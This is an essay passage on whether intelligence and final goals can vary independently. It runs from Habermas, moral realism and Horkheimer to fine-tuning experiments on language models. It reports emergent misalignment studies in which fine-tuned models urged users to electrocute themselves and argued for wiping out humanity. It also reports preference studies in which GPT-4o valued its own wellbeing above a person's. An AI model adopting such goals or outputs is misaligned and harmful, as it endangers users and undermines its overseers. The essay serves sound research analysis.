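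Habermas argued that anyone who argues seriously has already accepted the rules of argument, but the industrialists can decline the discussion and give orders instead, or argue only to deceive. He could reply that deception depends on most speakers being sincere, since nobody would believe liars if everyone lied. That is true of a language as a whole, but it does not stop a particular liar. A machine that counts sand could learn to give and ask for reasons perfectly, and use this skill to get the beach closed to tourists.

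Habermas also claimed less for reason than Plato did. He distinguished moral questions, about what is equally good for everyone, from ethical questions, about what makes a life go well for a particular person or community. He did not expect everyone to agree on ethical questions. If a retired man counts sand and bothers nobody, he breaks no rule that others could reasonably demand, so the claim that he is wasting his life needs some other basis.

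### The moral realist's argument

Moral realists hold that some moral statements are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Of the positions philosophers defend today, this is the closest to objective reason, although many realists make no claim about a rational order of the universe. A moral realist can state as a fact that saving a child is better than collecting stamps, just as one can state that seven is a prime number.

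A realist can argue against the orthogonality thesis as follows:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would know them.
3. Knowing them moves an agent to act on them.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would be moved to act morally.

Many philosophers accept that there are moral truths. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26 per cent anti-realism. This level of support makes moral realism a respectable view but doesn't establish that it is correct.

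Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek came close to the claim about intelligence in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They suggested that people evolved the ability to reason because it helped them survive, but that the same ability let them do higher mathematics and recognise that other people's good matters as much as their own. Evolution could hardly have given us only the useful part. Sharon Street had argued in 2006 that evolution gives us reason to doubt this kind of moral knowledge. We approve of caring for our children because ancestors who did so left more descendants, and this would have happened whether or not such care was truly good. If Street is right, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to match moral truths that exist independently of us. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that her argument affects our fondness for our own families more than the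 belief that everyone's good counts equally, a belief that does not obviously help anyone leave descendants.

Socrates defends the claim about motivation in Plato's *Protagoras*, where he says that nobody willingly does what they know to be bad. Internalism is the modern name for the view that moral judgment and motivation are necessarily connected. In an earlier survey by Bourget and Chalmers, in 2009, about 35 per cent of philosophers leaned towards internalism, 30 per cent leaned against it, and the rest gave other answers. Michael Stocker gave a familiar kind of counterexample in 1979: someone in a deep depression may still believe that helping others is good but no longer feel any inclination to do it.

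The three premises are harder to accept together than separately. Many philosophers who tie moral judgment most closely to motivation do so because they think a moral judgment expresses a feeling or a commitment, which makes it unclear whether there is anything to know. Many realists think there is something to know, but allow that someone could know what is right and not care. J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics* (1977) that a truth which moved everyone who knew it would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that Plato's Forms give a vivid picture of what such truths would have to be. He concluded that there are none. Such truths could be strange and still exist, but their strangeness means that a critic of Bostrom cannot simply assume they do.

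Even if all three premises are true, a stronger desire could outweigh the moral motive, as Bostrom's point about standing desires allows. The argument refutes him only if moral knowledge always produces a motive stronger than the agent's other desires.

### A missing faculty

Bostrom grants the realist, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts, that any fully rational agent would grasp them, and that whoever fully grasps them must act accordingly. He argues that the orthogonality thesis could still be true if an agent could be excellent at means-end reasoning while lacking "some faculty required for the full comprehension of the objective moral facts". He therefore rejects only the claim that intelligence, in his sense, always brings moral knowledge.

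A colour-blind chemist can be very good at her work, since she can find out whether a solution has turned red by measuring the light it absorbs. Similarly, a machine without moral insight could learn which actions people call wrong and how angrily they will react, which is all it needs for planning. Some realists have independent grounds for thinking that moral knowledge takes more than cleverness. Aristotle said that people must be brought up in good habits before they can profit from lectures on ethics, and the sand-counter has had no such upbringing.

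The comparison with colour works only if moral facts have no effect on what happens, or if a machine can predict their effects without understanding them. Nicholas Sturgeon argued in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that they do have effects. For example, we explain the rise of a movement against slavery partly by how unjust slavery was. Bostrom's definition of intelligence includes prediction, so a highly intelligent machine would have to track injustice in order to predict revolts.

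On this kind of realism, however, injustice consists of ordinary facts, such as who gets fed and who gets beaten, and a tyrant can know those facts better than anyone. Sturgeon's allies generally accept that someone can know them and not care. Thomas Nagel thought that recognising another person's pain as a reason can move us directly, but he did not think that values had to explain events in order to be real. On his view, a machine could predict every event without knowing any values. Realists thus tend to make moral facts either useful for prediction or compelling, but not both. Someone may yet combine the two, but until then Bostrom's reply seems to hold.

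### Dung and Petersen

Leonard Dung defends a similar conclusion in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* He considers two reasons for thinking a superintelligence must have good goals. One is that intelligence and the ability to reason about morality depend on each other. Much like Häggström, Dung answers that a machine might need to be good at moral reasoning to count as a superintelligence, but that this skill would not determine its goals.

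The other reason is the combination of moral realism and internalism. Dung thinks people who rely on this combination misunderstand what internalism implies. If nobody counts as making a moral judgment unless it motivates them, then a machine that is not motivated has not made one. This changes how we describe the machine but not how it behaves.

This answer shows that the realist's argument is ambiguous about what "knowing" means. A highly intelligent agent would plausibly know morality in the detached way an atheist can know canon law, but such knowledge need not move anyone. If knowing that cruelty is wrong includes recoiling from it, the knowledge does move people, but it is no longer obvious that intelligence brings it. The argument needs a single kind of knowledge that intelligence brings and that also moves whoever has it.

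Pain may be the realist's best example. Perhaps nobody can fully understand what agony is like without seeing that it is bad, and a mind that lacked this understanding would be missing a fact about the world. But a machine that had never felt pain could miss this fact and still predict very accurately what people will do to avoid pain. Torturers have felt pain and understand it well enough to choose their methods. A realist could say that they fail to see that a stranger's agony is as bad as their own. That may be right, but the failure does not seem to make them worse at planning.

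Steve Petersen's *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017) does not need all three of the realist's premises. Petersen starts from Bostrom's worry that goals which are good for human beings are too complicated for programmers to write down. If so, a superintelligence with complex goals will have to learn them, which requires reasoning about what its goals should be. Petersen adds that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's, and that a superintelligence would see this especially clearly. Its reasoning about its own goals might therefore include everyone else's, which would make it ethical reasoning. He presents this as grounds for hope, not as a proof.

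Ordinary prudence illustrates the point about the missing line. A man who saves for his old age is acting for someone whose tastes and opinions he may not share. If he can take that person's wishes into account, it is not obvious why he should ignore his neighbour's. Parfit, who devised the example of the man indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, used similar comparisons to argue that the boundary between persons matters less than we think.

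But a machine could give its own task far more weight than anyone else's without knowing exactly where "its own" ends, just as people work by day and sleep at night without knowing the exact minute when one becomes the other. Nor would including everyone's goals guarantee kindness, since some people's goals are cruel and the machine would need a reason to leave those out. A machine might also learn its goals in a narrower way, as a butler learns how his employer likes his eggs by watching him, without having to judge whether the employer deserves to be served.

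Petersen's argument also does not apply to a machine with a goal so simple that it does not have to learn it, such as counting sand. The argument covers the machines people are likely to build if they want them to have complex aims. It gives some reason to expect that such machines would consider other people's goals, but it does not refute the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible.

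### What Horkheimer's critique needs

Most of Horkheimer's complaint does not depend on objective reason. He objected that people had stopped thinking about what they live for and let whoever had the most power choose their ends. This objection requires only that some arguments about ends be better than others. Douglass's speech was a good argument, and so is telling a father who works every weekend "for the children" that the children would rather see him. Neither argument depends on Plato's Forms, and the second may well change what the father does.

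A tyrant might have no decent ideals to betray, want nothing that his cruelty prevents him from getting, and not care whether anyone agrees with him. To say that he is mistaken about what is worth wanting, and not only cruel, Horkheimer needs a moral truth that holds whatever the tyrant wants. Moral realism would supply one without the cosmic hierarchy that Horkheimer found mythological. In the 1930s he thought no such foundation was available, and the alternative he offered in 1947 does not provide one.

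The sand-counter resembles the tyrant more than it resembles Douglass's audience. It professes no ideals that it fails to live up to, and it has no children who would rather see it, so criticism from within has nothing to appeal to. The part of Horkheimer's critique that is easiest to defend therefore does not count against Bostrom's thesis. To refute the thesis, a critic has to return to a claim like Plato's, that there are truths about ends which no great intelligence could fail to see or disregard. Horkheimer regretted the loss of that belief, but he gave no argument that it was true.

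## Can intelligence and ends be separated in the AI systems that exist?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. Engineers also need to know whether they can change one without changing the other. Making a model more capable may also change its aims, and training meant to change its aims may reduce its skill. Similarly, a shower with separate hot and cold taps allows almost any combination of temperature and flow, but turning either tap changes both.

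### Weak and strong orthogonality

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Häggström and two colleagues distinguished two readings of Bostrom's phrase "can freely vary". The weak reading is that for more or less any pairing of intelligence and final goal, there is some environment in which that pairing is possible. The strong reading is that more or less any pairing is possible in every environment.

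Their counterexample to the strong version resembles Bostrom's agent that makes promise-keeping a final goal so that others will deal with it. Suppose a paperclip-maximiser promises Alice a reward for her help, but she refuses because she foresees that it will break the promise. It would make more paperclips if it visibly rewrote its goal so that breaking a promise counted as a great loss. A less intelligent machine might never notice this, so in such an environment a machine's final goal depends partly on its intelligence.

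Rewriting its goal helps a machine only if it needs other agents and they can at least partly observe what the goal is. Häggström and his colleagues accept the full thesis for a machine far more powerful than everyone around it, because such a machine does not need anyone's trust. A machine with a few powerful neighbours will probably rewrite part of its goal. They also imagine many equally advanced machines competing for scarce resources, where the slightest disadvantage is fatal. Each can gain a little by giving its allies more weight in its goal and paperclips less, and its rivals must do the same to survive. The survivors might all have nearly the same goal, with little weight on paperclips.

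That last case assumes that the machines cannot agree to limit the contest, but the milder case is enough to refute the strong version. It does not affect the weak version, which is closer to Bostrom's "could in principle". His warning about superintelligence depends on slightly more than the weak version, since a paperclip-maximiser that could exist only in some remote environment would not threaten us. But a machine has least reason to change its goal in the environment he fears, where it outclasses everyone else.

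### The obliqueness thesis

Yudkowsky uses "strong" for a different claim, that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The obliqueness thesis contradicts both this claim and the opposite view, that all agents' goals converge as their intelligence increases. Under this thesis, an agent's goals would shift as it became more intelligent, but different agents could still end up with different goals.

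One argument for obliqueness is that preferences should become more consistent as intelligence grows. An agent with little intelligence cannot calculate expected utilities in a complicated world, and its preferences may be circular. If it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, a trader can charge it a penny for each swap and return it to the drink it started with. A more intelligent agent would notice this and stop trading.

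Another argument is that different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choice. Suppose a woman will pay up to £1 to insure her shed against a flood. She may put the chance of a flood at 1 in 100 and the loss at £100, or the chance at 1 in 50 and the loss at £50. Either way, her expected loss is £1 (0.01 × £100 = 0.02 × £50), so she makes the same choice. Few dispute that intelligence changes beliefs. If we cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its values, we cannot be sure that intelligence leaves its values unchanged.

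Supporters of obliqueness also appeal to logical induction, a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Programs bet on the statements in a market, and a theorem-prover settles the bets. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and their probabilities can end up at almost any value, much as an agent might end up with almost any goal. But before then, these probabilities also shift to fit everything else the procedure has learned. The procedure has no obvious part that stays fixed while the rest improves.

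A defender of Bostrom can accept most of this. An agent can be consistent whatever it prefers, like the man who prefers hemlock to tea. We cannot tell from the woman's insurance whether she expects floods or dreads them, but we could show her a new flood map and see whether she changes her mind. Logical induction is a model of belief, and a final goal may not behave like an unprovable statement. Most importantly, if goals change without converging, intelligent agents can still have very different goals. The obliqueness thesis is a good reason to doubt that a system will keep its present goal as it becomes more capable, but it does not rule out a highly intelligent machine whose goal is to count sand.

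### Values as a filter

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that no mind could cope with the real world without a rich set of values. A chess player has about 30 moves to choose from each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences. The real world offers far more. AI researchers use the term "frame problem" for the difficulty of finding the few possibilities that matter. Heylighen thinks organisms avoid this problem because pain, appetite and fear direct their attention to what is relevant before they deliberate.

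A machine with a single goal would lack this help. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider rust, termites, lightning and burrowing rodents, and then the side effects of each remedy. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites, but the metal can rust.

Heylighen thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, avoid the problem because they learn from human writing, in which knowledge and values come together. A model completing "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly not add "OK", because that continuation would be very unlikely in the texts it learned from. He puts the probability that such a model would suggest human flesh as a raw material for paperclips at zero, and concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

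Chess is a difficult example for Heylighen's argument about relevance. The best chess programs beat every human player without examining anywhere near 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> games, because they can estimate which positions are promising. They do this without fear or pity. A machine might learn what matters for making paperclips in a similar way, and it could start work without a complete list of obstacles, as factory managers do. Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world and that a narrow filter might fail in an open one. If so, a paperclip-maximiser would be harder to build than it sounds. But the ability to pick out what is relevant, which a burglar uses to find open windows, need not make an agent decent.

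His claim about language models is easier to test. If learning from human writing makes a model's values inseparable from its knowledge, further training should not be able to remove the values and leave the knowledge.

### Training on a bad habit

A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues comes close to this test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, by training it further on examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes and not mentioning them. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

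The frequency of such answers depended heavily on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the well-known rate of 20 per cent came from eight questions Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both copies complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, while the insecure-code copy wrote that it would track the person down with a gun. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Training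 on reckless medical advice had a stronger effect and made all 12 open models misaligned on this measure. That is less surprising, since many of the sentences were about harming people.

For the orthogonality thesis, it matters whether the models kept their skills. A model that training has merely damaged may give horrible answers without any change in its aims. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore measured skill and misconduct separately. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They left out test questions on the subject of the training. Some kinds of misconduct were common beforehand, so they measured each increase as a share of the room left for one:

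shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 20 per cent of its answers before training and 60 per cent afterwards, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

Llama-3.3-70B had an average shift of 0.31 but lost only 1.7 percentage points on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. Gemma-3-12B had a shift of 0.22 and gained 1.3 points. Ministral-3-14B had the largest shift, 0.57, and lost almost 7 points, so some of its bad answers may result from damage to the model. The share of coherent answers fell in every model, by 11 points in Llama's case, and the misconduct scores cover only the coherent answers.

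Other experiments have also found that knowledge survives better than some other skills. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) is about training a model against what it already treats as true. The misaligned model scored within about one point of the original on a broad test of knowledge, but about five to eight points lower than a control model on following instructions.

These results support the claim that different pairings of intelligence and ends are possible. A short course of training is enough to make two copies of a model behave very differently while knowing about the same amount. Heylighen is probably right that language models acquire knowledge and values together, but they can later lose one and keep most of the other.

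This support is limited, however. The models' violent answers do not show that they have final goals, which they would pursue for their own sake. The science and mathematics tests do not measure the long-term planning that makes Bostrom's imaginary machines dangerous. The experiments also cover only a few kinds of bad conduct, whereas the thesis covers almost every possible goal.

### Conduct that changes in bundles

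The same experiments count against the idea that ends vary freely in practice. When the researchers changed how a model wrote code, its answers about violence changed too. If a model's aims were independent of one another, the researchers could have changed one without affecting the others.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to change only the narrow habit. They trained a model on risky financial advice, varied the pace of learning in several ways, and looked for a run in which the model learned the advice just as well but behaved better on other subjects. They found none that was meaningfully better. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that models reach general misalignment much more easily than the narrow kind. Narrow misalignment is therefore possible but harder to produce. The obliqueness thesis predicts this sort of difference,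 while Yudkowsky's strong claim rules it out.

Improving a model's behaviour in one respect also seems to improve it in others. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that giving misaligned models a second round of training, on examples of good conduct, made misaligned answers rare in most cases, whether or not those examples were related to the bad ones that had caused the misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Adjusting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty then lowered the rate to between 21 and 24 per cent.

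These bundles are fairly loose. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models that had identical rates on Betley's eight questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the shift in at least one kind of misconduct differed by more than 0.2 between the two models. Schreiber and Goldstein found that when training on insecure code caused misalignment, the models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task on average before the wider misconduct appeared, so stopping training early often prevented it. When the training data was medical advice, they could not prevent it without giving up more than a tenth of the task.

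A likely explanation is that the bundles come from human writing. A character who secretly leaves holes in a customer's software is also the kind who lies about other things, and a model that learns to continue the first pattern may continue the second. Betley and colleagues found some evidence for this. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same code did not make the model malicious. If this explanation is right, the bundles reflect what people have written rather than what intelligence requires, and a machine that learned from other material might have different ones. This helps defend Bostrom's thesis about possible minds, but it does little for a company whose models all learn from human writing.

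So far, size alone does not seem to protect a model's good conduct, although more capable models might still hold on to it better. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models changed more, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment across 13 models. Most of this correlation came from models with over 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size, but their largest model had only 70 billion parameters. The two newest models they tested changed least, although the training method may have left most of the relevant parts of one of them untouched.

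### Do larger models want the same things?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the preferences that models have before anyone deliberately changes them. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between two at a time. They also swapped the order of the options, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

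A model does not always make the same choice, so they gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², for how much that utility fluctuates. The probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ is the standard normal curve's rule for turning a gap into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a goldfish has 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the gap is 1 and the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

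This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent did. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility over 60 per cent of the time.

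This consistency does not challenge the orthogonality thesis. A more relevant finding is that the preferences of different models became more alike as the models became more capable. Among these models, then, a model's capability partly predicts its preferences, which would not be true if intelligence and ends varied independently.

The agreement may have a cause other than intelligence. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models converge because they learned from much the same data, which would make them more alike the better they learned it. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train very capable models on very different data. The 23 models also date from early 2025 or before, and the trend may not have continued.

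The models also weren't converging on anything Plato would have recognised as the good. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. The method may exaggerate such preferences, because it forced models to pick A or B even when they would otherwise have refused to rank lives. Still, a believer in objective reason could not cite these results as evidence that intelligence leads to moral truth.

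Mazeika and colleagues also deliberately changed a model's preferences by training it to choose as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. Its political bias decreased, even in cases the training had not covered. Someone could presumably use the same method to copy the preferences of a much worse assembly. The study therefore supports both the conclusion that capable models' preferences tend to cluster and the conclusion that trainers can move a model away from the cluster.

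### Giving a model reasons

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document that describes the character and values it wants them to have and that it uses in training. Much of it explains Anthropic's reasons for favouring these values rather than simply listing rules, and the company hopes that Claude will come to endorse them. Anthropic is thus giving a machine arguments about ends, the kind of reasoning Horkheimer complained that people had abandoned.

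This does not show that the machine judges the arguments. A tobacco company could write an equally long document in favour of selling cigarettes to children, and training on it might produce a model that defended the practice just as fluently. A model trained on good reasons for honesty may repeat them because it has weighed them or only because it has learned to reproduce them. Anthropic acknowledges that training may instil the wrong values, which is one of its reasons for asking Claude not to undermine human oversight.

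Yet a model may still be able to judge the values that people taught it. People learn most of their values from parents and teachers, and some later examine those values and keep them for good reasons.

A better test would vary the reasons given for a value. Researchers could train one copy of a model on sound arguments for the value, another on absurd arguments for it, and a third on the value alone. If all three copies behaved alike, the first two had probably not adopted the value because of the arguments. If the second copy rejected both the absurd arguments and the value, that would be some evidence of judgment, although a model could also have learned from human writing which arguments people find absurd. The experiments on emergent misalignment are a reason not to expect too much, because a few thousand examples of bad code, without any arguments, were enough to change the models'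 good conduct.
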